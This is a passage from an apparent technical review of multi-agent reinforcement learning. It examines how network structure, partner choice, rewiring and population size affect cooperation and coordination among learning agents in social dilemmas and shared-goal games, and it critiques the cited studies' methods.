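Two further tests concerned robustness. When every learner had a 50 per cent chance of failing to update in each iteration, central learning made no progress in half the iterations, because every agent depended on one learner. Among 250 networked agents, about 125 still produced new policies in each iteration, which the others could copy. The networked agents outperformed independent learners in both games. They also outperformed central learning throughout the gathering game and learned faster than central learning for long periods in the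 corner game.

In the other test, 200 untrained agents joined a population of 50 that was already learning. Networked newcomers copied the existing policies. In the corner game, their arrival did not disturb the networked population with the largest radius, but central learning took a long time to recover and independent learning suffered badly. Benjamin and Abate also tested populations of 25 to 500 without adding agents during learning, and networked learning generally worked equally well at every size from 50 up.

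The comparison with central learning supports choosing among many updates more than it supports decentralisation as such. The central learner trains on one agent's experience and sends its update to everyone, good or bad, while the networked population produces 250 updates and selects among them. A central server that collected all 250 ratings could make the same selection. An ablation that fixed τ at 100 also suggests that selection matters. At that value, even the largest possible difference in ratings, about 10, makes a policy only 1.1 times as likely to be adopted, so copying is almost random. Networked agents then lost their advantage over independent learners in the corner game, though at some radii they kept an advantage in returns in the gathering game.

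Both games reward agents for doing what others do, so an agent usually gains when a neighbour adopts its policy. This gives it a reason to share the policy and rate it honestly. Benjamin and Abate chose such games for this reason and did not analyse how much false information would upset the equilibrium. Under the rule, if τ is small, one falsely high rating could spread a bad policy across the network in as many rounds as the network's diameter. False information also spreads between language-model agents. The method further assumes that a policy that works for one agent works for another. This is true of identical robots on a grid but often not of junctions with different layouts.

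*Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2024), a follow-up using neural networks, adds a graph of which agents can observe which others. For example, robots might see only those nearby but exchange messages with distant ones by satellite. Agents count the others they can see and use messages to improve their estimate of how the whole population is distributed. Networked learners outperformed both central and independent ones, by a wider margin than when the learners used tables. One reason is that with neural networks some updates are much better than others, so selecting among them helps more.

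### When fast spreading hurts the search

Copying the best-rated policy also makes agents alike, which can end a search too early. Suppose one of 100 agents quickly finds a mediocre policy while another is slowly working towards a much better one. On a complete graph where everyone adopts the highest-rated policy, all 100 agents follow the mediocre one after one round, and the slower agent abandons its progress. On a ring, the mediocre policy gains at most two agents per round, so at most 21 agents follow it after ten rounds. If the slower agent's policy earns a higher rating before the mediocre one reaches it, the better policy spreads instead.

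David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because slower networks preserved a variety of solutions. Adjodah, Calacci and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in deep learning in *Leveraging Communication Topologies Between Learning Agents in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents are parallel copies of one learner, each working on its own copy of the same task. No agent affects another's reward, so there is no interaction graph and agents can influence each other only through communication.

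Each agent holds its own parameters for a neural network that controls a simulated walking body. It tries a randomly altered version for one episode, then moves its parameters towards its neighbours' altered versions, giving more weight to those that scored higher. The usual central controller amounts to a complete graph. With 1,000 agents, Erdős–Rényi graphs containing half of all possible links did better than complete graphs on all five tasks. The smallest gain was 10 per cent. The largest was on one of two tasks with a humanoid body, where the score rose ninefold, from 762 to 6,847 points. On the other humanoid task, 1,000 agents on such a graph did about as well as 3,000 on a complete one, and performance rose further as the researchers removed more links.

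These graphs are sparse only compared with complete graphs. With a link probability of one half, each agent has about 500 neighbours, and almost any two agents are at most two links apart. In each iteration, the algorithm also had a probability of 0.8 of giving all agents the best agent's parameters, so it used the graph in only about one iteration in five. Adjodah and colleagues checked that this broadcast could not explain the gain. Agents with the broadcast but no links learned practically nothing, and complete graphs with the broadcast still did worse than the sparser ones.

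A smaller learning rate may also account for part of the improvement, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The update rule, as written, adds up the contributions of an agent's neighbours but divides by the total number of agents, so halving the number of links also halves the average step. However, a smaller learning rate cannot explain why Erdős–Rényi graphs also did better than small-world and preferential-attachment graphs with the same average density in a test with 100 agents.

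Adjodah and colleagues attribute the gains to diversity. On a complete graph, all agents receive the same reports and move in similar directions, while agents with different neighbours spread out over more of the possible solutions. They support this with an upper bound on how much the agents' updates can vary, which is lowest for complete graphs. However, the bound doesn't show how much the updates actually vary.

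Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, gave 500 agents the common goal of maximising the population's average reward. The agents estimate this average by passing on rewards labelled with the sender's identity, so that no agent counts the same reward twice. They then copy policies as before, with one round of communication per iteration. Two games reward gathering, which requires agreement, and four reward spreading out (for example, over a set of targets), which requires variety.

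Networked agents outperformed independent ones in all six games at every broadcast radius. In the gathering games, larger radii did better, and those of 0.6 or less fell short of central learning. In the spreading games, smaller radii generally did better, most clearly when the agents had to cover several targets. All radii beat central learning in these games, where giving every agent the same policy barely improved returns. Some copying helped because it replaced poor policies with better ones, but beyond a certain point the loss of variety lowered returns more than the better policies raised them. The proof that copying beats independent learning in spreading games assumes that copying never reaches this point.

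Benjamin and Abate's further tests, which removed parts of the algorithm, suggest that most of the advantage came from copying policies rather than from estimating the average reward or the distribution. This matters for social dilemmas because agents train on the average reward but rate policies by individual return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same partners, so copying by individual return could spread defection through a population meant to pursue the common good. The theorems exclude policies that do well at others' expense, because they assume that an agent's return depends only on the quality of its own policy and on how many others share it.

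Benjamin and Abate expect the benefit of having different policies to fade as the population grows. A very large population can spread out even if every agent follows the same policy, as long as that policy is random. If it sends each agent to one of four targets with equal probability, about a quarter of the agents will arrive at each.

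## Simulations of learners in social dilemmas on graphs

The convergence theorems describe learners without memory, which defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma on every graph. A learner that sees its opponent's last move could instead reward cooperation and punish defection. Simulations show that the graph affects whether learners do this, but why it does is less clear.

Son and colleagues placed 32 deep Q-learners on a graph, each with its own small neural network. In every round, each agent played the dilemma once with a random neighbour and could also be picked by others, so it played about twice. It saw only whether its opponent had cooperated in the opponent's previous game, which may have been against a different agent. After each round, it trained on the games it had just played and then discarded them. The researchers generated 100 graphs of each of three types, ran the learners for 100,000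 rounds and measured how often both players defected in the last 100 rounds.

| Graph type | What varied | Average degree | Share of games with mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | link probability, 0.1 to 1 | 3 to 31 | almost total in most graphs with a link probability above 0.2 |
| Preferential attachment | links per new agent, 1 to 4 | 2 to 7 | at most 0.6 if the average path length exceeds 3; often above 0.8 if it is below 2.5 |
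| Small-world | rewiring probability, 0 to 1 | 4 | below 0.6 if the average path length exceeds 3.5; up to 0.9 or more if it is below 3 |

With 5 per cent exploration, two agents that both prefer to defect do so together in 95 per cent of their games, so a mutual defection rate of 95 per cent counts as total defection here. The rate can be much lower even when cooperation is uncommon. If every agent cooperated independently 23 per cent of the time, it would be about 60 per cent.

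### Degree, path length or clustering

Son and colleagues conclude that the number of neighbours and the average path length are the main factors. In the first two graph types, these change together, so the results cannot separate their effects. The Erdős–Rényi results also rest on few informative cases. Link probabilities were spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, so only about 11 of the 100 graphs had a probability below 0.2, where the outcome varied. Every graph had 32 agents, so the results do not show how the number of agents affects cooperation.

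The payoffs have a benefit–cost ratio of 5, so under the rule for agents that copy their neighbours, cooperation would be favoured below an average degree of 5. The Erdős–Rényi graphs reach that average at a link probability of 0.16, close to where defection took over. The preferential-attachment graphs have an average degree of 3.8 with two links per new agent and 5.4 with three, and defection was highest with three or four links. Both types therefore roughly fit the rule. The small-world graphs do not, because defection rose with rewiring even though their average degree stayed at 4.

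This comparison is imprecise. For a regular graph of only 32 agents, the exact version of the rule puts the threshold at degree 4, which is the degree of the unrewired ring. Rewiring makes degrees uneven, which usually makes cooperation harder for copying agents too. Changing the payoffs would be a better test. If the rule governed these learners, doubling the benefit–cost ratio to 10 should raise the threshold for a regular graph of this size from degree 4 to about 6.4. Son and colleagues used one ratio throughout, and their agents don't copy each other, so the fit may well be a coincidence.

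The loss of local clusters could explain the small-world results as easily as the shorter paths could. On the unrewired ring, half of all pairs of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, compared with about 13 per cent in a random graph of the same size and degree.

### Why more neighbours might mean more defection

A learner that sees only its opponent's last action has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, retaliate by copying that action, or do the opposite of it. Son and colleagues calculate that, against an opponent that always retaliates and at their discount factor of 0.99, constant cooperation is worth 20, alternating between cooperation and defection 0.15, and constant defection −19.5. At a discount factor of 0.2, all three are worth 0.25. Son and colleagues argue that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row,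 which has an effect similar to lowering the discount factor.

Some of the evidence from Ku and colleagues is consistent with this argument. In their lattice simulations, cooperation became negligible at every neighbourhood size when the discount factor was 0.7 or less. If the argument is right, cooperation should also be easiest for an agent that always meets the same partner. But when Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained very similar learners in permanent pairs in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, both learned to defect every time.

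The update rule may explain this. After defecting, the learner adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of what it observes next, which is its next opponent's previous action. That opponent chose the action before it could react to the defection. The retaliation arrives one game later and lowers the estimate for whatever the learner does in that game. The calculated loss from constant defection is real, but a one-step learner that cannot see its own last move has trouble linking the loss to its defection. The pairs of Q-learners that did sustain cooperation in the review by Zheng and colleagues followed a rule that requires knowing one's own last action. It is therefore unclear what keeps mutual defection low on the sparse graphs.

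Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster on small-world graphs when paths are short. But slower spread along longer paths would only delay the outcome. The two most distant agents on the unrewired ring are 8 links apart, so defection could take 12,500 rounds to cross each link and still get from one to the other by the end of the simulation. If path length matters, it is probably because it changes the behaviour the learners settle on.

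### One policy for 900 agents

A second set of simulations kept the degree at 4 but changed which agents were connected, with quite different results. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) gave 900 agents a single neural network. The network's input for each agent was that agent's last action and those of its four neighbours, and the agent's reward was its average payoff over its four games. The network trained on the pooled experiences of all agents. Sharing a network in this way is common and reduces the data needed, but it means the agents are not independent learners.

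Agents choose by the softmax rule. The exploration rate T falls steadily over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then switch learning off, fix T at 0.1 and measure cooperation over 5,000 steps. They vary how high T is during training, summarised by its average over the first half of the schedule. They also vary the cost of cooperating from 0.1 to 0.4, where the benefit to the partner is 1 plus the cost.

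Averaged over 30 runs per setting, cooperation fell smoothly as either early exploration or the cost increased. The network still settled reliably, but the gap between its values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased. Every run was tested at the same T, so the decline must come from what the network learned rather than from random moves during the test. Weng and Lee report the same decline in a further test that they describe as free of exploration, but the setting they give, T = 1, would make the softmax rule more random.

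They attribute this to the agents sharing one network, which has to fit conflicting data from agents in different surroundings. To check this, they split the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. The highest cost at which cooperation survived then stopped falling at high exploration and partly recovered. However, they counted cooperation as surviving at 55 per cent for the single network but at only 15 per cent for the groups, which cooperated far less to begin with. This evidence suggests that sharing a network makes cooperation more sensitive to exploration but also allows much more cooperation.

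A different intervention better supports the diagnosis. When the neural network also received the current exploration rate and the stage of training as inputs, cooperation no longer fell with exploration and even rose slightly. Either input alone helped only over part of the range. With both, the neural network can assign different values to four neighbours cooperating by chance, when everybody is choosing almost at random, and four cooperating in a stable pattern later in training.

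For the comparison of graphs, Weng and Lee set the cost at 0.25, which gives the same benefit–cost ratio of 5 as in the experiments of Son and colleagues. Cooperation was nearly identical on a square grid, a random graph and a graph divided into modules, all with exactly four neighbours per agent. The average path length is about 15 on the grid and between 5 and 6 on the random graph, so shorter paths did no visible harm. On a small-world graph, by contrast, cooperation was low at every exploration level. (The abstract attributes the loss of cooperation to random networks, but in the results only the small-world graph shows it.)

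Weng and Lee attribute this exception to long-range links, but the random graph has many of these too. A simpler explanation is that rewiring usually leaves some agents with more or fewer than four neighbours, while the neural network has inputs for exactly four. Testing a small-world graph in which every agent keeps four neighbours would show which explanation is right.

### Choosing a partner

In all these simulations, the graph or chance determines who plays whom. Anastassacos and colleagues had earlier let the learners choose their partners, and Son and colleagues' later partner-selection experiments came from this work. In a population of 20, each agent sees every agent's last action, picks a partner and plays one round of the dilemma with it. The chosen agent cannot refuse. Each agent uses one neural network to pick partners and another to play, and both learn only from the agent's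 own payoffs, which correspond to a benefit–cost ratio of 3.

With random partners, the agents soon learned to defect and never stopped. With choice, they went through four phases:

1. They learned to defect, because they could not yet pick partners sensibly.
2. By about 2,500 episodes they were picking partners who had last cooperated, and exploiting them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to retaliate, and exploitation paid less.
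4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last action.

Letting agents choose their partners solves part of the problem with random matching. An agent's last action affects who picks it next, so defecting has consequences from the next game onward. Cooperators also play more games, which gives them more chances to earn.

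More exploration took the population through the phases faster but left less cooperation at the end. With too little exploration, the agents had not reached cooperation even after twice as many episodes. Retaliation also harms the agent that retaliates, because punishing a defector puts a defection on its own record and others then avoid it. Unconditional cooperators therefore earned the most, although cooperation survived only because other agents punished defectors.

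Son and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 agents, any of which could choose any other, in 20 runs of 200,000 rounds for each setting. They varied how much agents knew about each other by showing them the last 1, 5 or 10 actions and, in half the settings, their opponent's identity, coded as a five-digit binary number.

Without identities, the final level of mutual cooperation did not differ significantly with the length of the record, but cooperation took longer to develop when records were longer. It spread within 50,000 rounds when agents saw one action, and took about 100,000 to peak when they saw five or ten. Retaliators have some defections on their records, so a longer record can distinguish them from unconditional cooperators, while a single cooperative act cannot. Defectors with longer records to go on could therefore single out the unconditional cooperators and avoid the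 rest, and cooperation recovered only once most of those victims had learned to retaliate.

Adding identities to a record of one action cut mutual cooperation to below 30 per cent. When records of five or ten actions included identities, mutual cooperation was above 50 per cent, and the confidence intervals overlapped those for the settings without identities.

According to Son and colleagues, identities make learning harder for cooperators than for defectors. Few agents pick a defector, so it mostly plays the partner it has picked and only needs to learn to exploit that one. A cooperator attracts many exploiters and has to learn to retaliate against each of them separately. Identities increase the number of situations it faces from two, an opponent that last cooperated or one that last defected, to 62. The number of situations cannot fully explain this difficulty, however, because a record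 of ten actions increases it enormously and yet restored cooperation. Son and colleagues suggest that a richer record leads agents to rely more on behaviour than on identity, so they can apply what they learn from one opponent to others.

The experiment gave the identity to both the picking and the playing network, so it does not show which network's use of it harmed cooperation. In the earlier study, cooperation emerged when only the picking network could tell the candidates apart, by their position in the input. This suggests that the playing network's use of the identity caused the harm, but the two studies also differ in their payoffs and learning algorithms.

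### Cutting links to defectors

Agents can also change the interaction graph. *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) simulates agents that keep separate Q-values for each neighbour, so they can cooperate with one and defect against another. At fixed intervals, an agent that cooperated while its neighbour defected may cut the link. It decides using a second set of Q-values, trained on the payoffs accumulated since its last chance to cut links. It then links to an agent with the same behaviour, whether cooperation or defection. The graphs start with a few hubs and an average degree of 4.

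In the main experiment, 50,000 agents learned for ten million steps, with 30 runs per setting. When agents could rewire at every step, more than 90 per cent of actions were cooperative for most costs up to about 0.18 (a benefit–cost ratio of 6.6). When they could rewire only every 100 steps, cooperation fell sharply once the cost exceeded 0.15. Cooperation partly recovered in mild dilemmas when the interval was 10,000 steps. Weng and Lee suggest that frequent rewiring lets agents escape exploitation quickly and rare rewiring lets them judge a relationship over a long time, while rewiring at intermediate intervals does neither well.

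How much of this is due to learning depends on how often agents can rewire. At a cost of 0.18, agents that cut links at random but then sought out cooperators reached almost complete cooperation when they could rewire at every step. Learning when to cut links became useful as chances to rewire grew rarer. Combined with a search for cooperators or for similar agents, it kept cooperation above 80 per cent at every interval. The search needs a record of how strangers behave, which a decentralised system would have to gather and share. Adding a communication link to do this could therefore help agents remove harmful interaction links.

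Agents can learn to keep such a record themselves. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten agents shared their opinions of everyone with their neighbours on a graph but played against random partners. They learned both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. Cooperation emerged on small-world, preferential-attachment and complete communication graphs.

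Hubs cooperated fully when Weng and Lee's agents could rewire freely, but hardly cooperated in the fixed graphs of Ku and colleagues. Ku and colleagues' hubs had to choose one action for all their neighbours, whereas Weng and Lee's hubs could treat each neighbour differently, and the neighbours they exploited could leave. The sample of learned values that Weng and Lee present as representative does not fit the account. It favours defection in every situation, and favours cutting a link only after mutual cooperation, so a population of such agents would cooperate less than 90% of the time.

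### More learners at the same degree

Few simulations of social dilemmas change the number of learners while holding their degree fixed. The two by Weng and Lee come closest. One compared 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents sharing one policy on a grid. Cooperation fell as exploration increased, in almost the same way at all three sizes, but it was slightly lower in the larger populations when exploration was weak. This difference may be mostly due to the agents' shared store of experiences. If the store held 90,000 experiences throughout, it covered the last 100 steps for 900 agents but only the last 36 for 2,500, and in a separate test, smaller stores reduced cooperation when exploration was weak. The rewiring study covered 10,000 to 100,000 agents, and cooperation no longer changed with size from 20,000 up.

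Both results suggest that the number of agents alone has little effect on cooperation once a population is large. But the agents share a policy in one study and change the graph in the other. There appears to be no comparable test for independent learners on a fixed graph, the case that Son and colleagues examined with 32 agents.

Other simulations change the number of agents and something else at once. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, removed agents from a grid of 10,000 sites and found that cooperation among the remaining Q-learners rose as the grid emptied. Part of the rise is an artefact, because when only a tenth of the sites are occupied, about 66 per cent of agents have no neighbours. These agents get no reward whatever they do, so they choose at random, and their choices alone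 make about a third of all actions cooperative.

Larger groups can weaken a method built to encourage cooperation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tests groups of two to twelve learners that consider how the others are doing. One variant averages the scores of all other agents when it updates a policy, so the response to any one agent shrinks as 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents. In the game Escape Room, this variant achieved at least two thirds of the best possible result with up to ten agents, but none of it with twelve. Another variant, which builds concern for others into the reward, achieved the best possible result with three to twelve agents.

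*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that large, fully connected populations need not defect. Each of its 2,500 agents plays a long repeated dilemma with every other. An agent's strategy is a pair of probabilities, one of cooperating after its partner cooperated and one of cooperating after its partner defected. At every step, all agents shift these probabilities in the direction that most increases their own average payoff. Cooperating more raises an agent's payoff against a given partner if the difference between that partner's two probabilities exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, here one half.

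When all agents learned at the same speed, they all ended up defecting. When their speeds varied widely around the same average, they reached almost full cooperation, even with a benefit–cost ratio of only 2 and thousands of partners each. In both cases the agents first stopped forgiving defection. In the mixed population, slow learners were still returning cooperation at that point, which made cooperating advantageous for the others again.

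Wolfe and Plotkin also compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. In the smallest, the same settings sometimes led to cooperation and sometimes to defection. In the largest, given settings nearly always produced the same outcome, with a sharp boundary between those that led to cooperation and those that led to defection. Adding agents, which also added partners, made the outcome more predictable without generally reducing cooperation. In one case, with equal learning speeds and a little random noise, a population reached cooperation even though an isolated pair still ended in mutual defection.

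Two features of the model probably explain why its results differ from those of Son and colleagues on dense graphs. First, each pair plays its own repeated game, so a defector faces retaliation from the partner it exploited, however many other partners they both have. Second, the learners follow the exact gradient of their long-run payoff, which includes the losses from that retaliation. A Q-learner that meets random neighbours and sees only one past action has neither advantage.

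## Simulations of learners with a shared goal as numbers grow

Agents that share a goal gain nothing by defecting, so they do not need retaliation or reputation to keep cooperating. They can still end up with a poor joint outcome, as in the timing game of the first section, where the better action does worse while partners explore.

### How two agents miss the best outcome

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, traced these failures to their causes and tested several kinds of Q-learner on each. Two of their test games come from a 1998 paper by Claus and Boutilier. Both agents always receive the same payoff, so each cell needs only one number. This is the penalty game:

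| | Partner: a | Partner: b | Partner: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent: c** | k | 0 | 10 |

With k = 0, the risk is miscoordination. Actions a and c are equally good, but an agent that picks a while its partner picks c earns nothing. Two learners usually avoid this because early luck with one pair of actions leads both to favour it. Ordinary Q-learners found an optimal outcome in all 500 of Matignon and colleagues' runs.

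With k = −100, the same two outcomes become shadowed equilibria. An equilibrium is shadowed if the worst payoff after one agent deviates from it is lower than the worst payoff after one agent deviates from some other joint action. If one agent deviates from a–a, the pair's payoff can fall by 110, whereas a deviation from b–b lowers it by at most 2. Against a partner that chooses at random, a and c earn −30 on average and b earns 0.67, so b looks best. The success rate depended on how quickly the agents reduced their exploration, and ranged from 0 to 97 per cent across seven schedules.

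Relative overgeneralisation is what happens when learners follow such averages to a worse equilibrium. The climbing game shows it:

| | Partner: a | Partner: b | Partner: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, the row agent earns an average of −6.3 from *a*, −5.7 from *b* and 1.7 from *c*. The column agent also does best with *c*, so both move to *c* and earn 5. The row agent then discovers that *b* earns 6 against *c*, and its partner follows it to *b*, which raises the payoff to 7. They stop there because if one agent switched to *a* alone, the payoff would fall to −30. Ordinary Q-learners reached the payoff of 11 in only 16 per cent of runs.

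Training with more information doesn't necessarily help. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared separate critics with a central critic in this game, and the shadowed equilibrium misled both kinds of learner. The central critic correctly rates a–a highest, but each agent still adjusts its own policy to the average over what its partner does. Matignon and colleagues' "hysteretic" learners do better by being optimistic. They raise an estimate quickly after a good result and lower it slowly after a bad one, on the assumption that a partner's exploration probably caused the bad result. They always reached the payoff of 11 when payoffs were fixed, but never when every payoff was random.

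### More agents in the same game

*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper, extends the climbing game to n agents with three actions each. The payoff is n if all choose the best action, n/2 if none do and 0 if only some do. If the other agents choose at random, the best action earns n(1/3)^(n−1) on average, while either alternative earns (n/2)(2/3)^(n−1), which is 2^(n−2) times as much. The alternatives therefore look as good as the best action with two agents, 8 times as good with five and 256 times as good with ten.

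The experience that would correct this mistake also becomes rarer as agents are added. If N agents explore independently by the ε-greedy rule with m actions each, the probability that they all try a given action that none of them currently prefers is (ε/m)^N. For ε = 0.05 and three actions, this happens on average once in 3,600 rounds with two agents and once in about 780 million rounds with five.

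*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) avoids the problem by having agents explore in unison, using a shared random seed. Each agent updates its estimates only after rounds in which everyone chose the same action. The experience needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of agents. In tests, up to 200 agents learned to sustain a simulated fishery. The method requires a signal after every round showing whether all the actions matched, and it can only find outcomes in which everyone acts alike.

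Matignon and colleagues tested two to five agents in a larger penalty game. The team earns 10 if at least half the agents choose a and the rest c, but −100 if fewer than half choose a and the rest c. Replacing a with b lowers the reward to 2 and removes the penalty. The researchers tuned exploration for each team size and gave larger teams more rounds. The table shows how often the learners found the best outcome. "Frequency-based" learners value an action partly by how often it has earned its highest reward so far.

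| Agents | Rounds | Ordinary Q-learning, fixed payoffs | Ordinary Q-learning, noisy payoffs | Frequency-based, noisy payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 50,000 | 100% | 6% | 92% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 100% | 10% | 94% |

With fixed payoffs and careful tuning, adding agents did not harm cooperation, at least up to five agents. With noisy payoffs, cooperation collapsed as agents were added, probably because a learner could no longer tell whether a payoff changed by chance or because a partner was exploring. But the noisy version also changed the alternative's payoff from 2 to either 12 or 6. That averages 9, close to the best payoff of 10, which may explain part of the collapse.

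Deep learners show a similar pattern, though the evidence is thinner. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adding a third agent to a predator–prey task left every method except the paper's own stuck at a poor outcome. The extra agent also made the task's states and dynamics more complex, so the penalty for miscoordinating was not the only source of added difficulty.

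Matignon and colleagues' largest test is evidence to the contrary. They simulated a surface of 270 small actuators that push an object towards a goal. Each actuator learns independently and knows only the object's position. After 300 trials, ordinary Q-learners needed about 20 steps, while the best policies would take 3 if actions never misfired. The learners' policies still fluctuated, but they had clearly learned something, and Matignon and colleagues concluded that "size is not always a problem". At most 16 actuators touch the object at once, so each agent has few others to coordinate with at any moment. In the stability theorems, too, neighbours matter more than total numbers. The researchers also cut each actuator's exploration rate to 0.0005, but at least one of the 270 still explored in about 13 per cent of steps.

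### Up to 288 agents heading for one goal

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) varies the number of agents over a much wider range. The agents move on a square grid with sides of 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells and try to reach a single goal. Each agent loses 0.005 per step, receives a reward of 1 on arrival and then waits. Agents fill between 0.03125 and 0.5 of the cells. The study omits the most crowded version of the largest grid, leaving 19 conditions with 2 to 288 agents. Yamaguchi trained each condition for up to 1,500 episodes with 50 random seeds, then switched exploration off and counted a trial as a success only if every agent reached the goal.

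A second measure, the stability index, is based on the gap between a Q-learner's old estimate and the value it moves towards, which was 1 in the traffic-light example of the first section. Yamaguchi takes the variance v of this gap during training and computes S = 1 − v/v_max, where v_max is the largest variance in any condition. The idea is that non-stationarity, which Yamaguchi calls "kernel drift", makes the gap vary more.

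Plotting both measures revealed three regimes. Success and stability were both high on small, sparse grids, while success was close to zero on large or crowded ones. In a "fragile" strip between them, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed. With 16 agents on the 16-cell grid, for example, arrival times converged quickly and joint arrivals rose smoothly. With 18 agents on the 24-cell grid, both repeatedly collapsed and recovered. High success occurred only where agents arrived at similar times, so Yamaguchi concluded that coordination requires synchronised arrival and that drift disrupts it.

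Occasional, independent failures by individual agents are enough to predict most of this map. If each agent reaches the goal in 99 per cent of trials, independently of the others, all N agents succeed with probability 0.99^N. The table gives the number of agents in each condition, with this probability in brackets.

| Side of grid | Density 0.03125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
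| 8 | 2 (98%) | 4 (96%) | 8 (92%) | 16 (85%) | 32 (72%) |
| 16 | 8 (92%) | 16 (85%) | 32 (72%) | 64 (53%) | 128 (28%) |
| 24 | 18 (83%) | 36 (70%) | 72 (48%) | 144 (24%) | 288 (6%) |
| 32 | 32 (72%) | 64 (53%) | 128 (28%) | 256 (8%) | not run |

In this model, success falls with both density and grid size, although no agent affects any other. *s³* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for language models, putting the chance that one member of a swarm receives everybody's information at q^(N−1). The actual decline was steeper, since success dropped towards zero at high density even on the smallest grid. But an individual arrival rate of 90 per cent would be enough to explain that drop, because the chance that all agents arrive would then be 81 per cent with 2 agents and 3 per cent with 32. Showing that agents do worse in a crowd would require data on how often each one arrives.

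The design also confounds the number of agents with distance, because at a fixed density, doubling the side of the grid quadruples the number of agents and lengthens every journey. Three of the 19 conditions have 32 agents at different densities, so comparing them can separate these effects. The null model predicts the same success rate in all three, so any difference would have to come from crowding or distance. The difference between the results for 16 and 18 agents already suggests that something other than the number of agents matters.

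The rule for ending an episode could be more damaging. Training episodes stop once the total reward reaches 0.8 per agent, and Yamaguchi gives no separate rule for evaluation. If the agents have taken 20 steps each on average, the total reaches that level when 90 per cent of them have arrived. A team of 2 or 4 cannot reach it until every agent has arrived. A team of 256 would reach it with about 25 agents still on their way, and the trial would count as a failure. If evaluation used this rule, a large team could succeed only if its last members arrived almost together. That would produce the link between success and synchronised arrival, which the task doesn't require, since early arrivals wait. The rule can't have stopped every larger team, because the 16 agents did learn to arrive together.

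The regimes depend heavily on how the map is built. Yamaguchi sets the thresholds for high success and high stability at the 60th percentile of the 19 conditions, so about 40 per cent of them count as high on each measure however the learners perform. The map shows each condition's distance from the point where the two thresholds meet, which is large both for conditions well above the two thresholds and for those well below them. Even a smooth decline would therefore show two boundaries with a strip between them.

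It is also unclear what the stability index measures. According to the main text, stability falls as the grid grows, but the appendix gives a larger variance for the small grids, which by the formula would make them less stable.

Yamaguchi's agents share one neural network and one store of 100,000 experiences, and only an identifier in the input lets the network treat them differently. Yamaguchi calls them independent learners, but they are not independent in the sense used here. If every step by every agent is stored, the store covers the last 50,000 steps for 2 agents but only the last 347 for 288, which is less than two full-length episodes. Weng and Lee's larger populations may have had the same problem.

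Yamaguchi's strongest evidence that drift causes the three regimes comes from removing the agents' identifiers, on the two smaller grids and with 25 seeds. Without identifiers, the variance of the gaps stayed low, success no longer changed with density, and the regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi infers that small differences between agents create the drift, which creates the regimes. But Yamaguchi defines drift here as a difference between agents at a given time, and identical agents also change one another's environment while their shared policy is changing. The coordinated regime disappeared too, so low variance was not enough for coordination. The identifiers may simply have helped by letting agents take different routes.

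### Agreeing on signals

Yamaguchi's agents have no fixed graph, because any agent can obstruct any other. In *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020) placed ten deep Q-learners on a graph and gave them a task that required them to invent a code. In each round, a randomly chosen agent played with one of its neighbours. The speaker sent one of four signals and picked one of four actions, and the listener saw the signal and picked an action too. Both earned a reward if the actions matched, and each received a small penalty for overusing an action, so always choosing the same one was not a solution. After some failures, the learners also received their partner's action as the correct answer. The researchers varied how often this happened and ran each simulation for 120,000 rounds.

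| Graph | Average degree | Agreement across the group | Consistency of each agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | local dialects | highest |
| Small-world | 2.2 | local dialects | highest |
| Random | 2 | almost complete | intermediate |
| Complete | 9 | almost complete | lowest |

Consistency here means how closely an agent's actions correspond to the signals it sends or receives. In a further test on random graphs, consistency fell as average degree rose, then levelled off at about five neighbours. An agent with more partners has more codes to adapt to. Agreement across the group depended on more than average degree, since the ring and the random graph have the same average degree but only the ring broke up into dialects. Within these dialects, even a single agent could use one code as speaker and another as listener.

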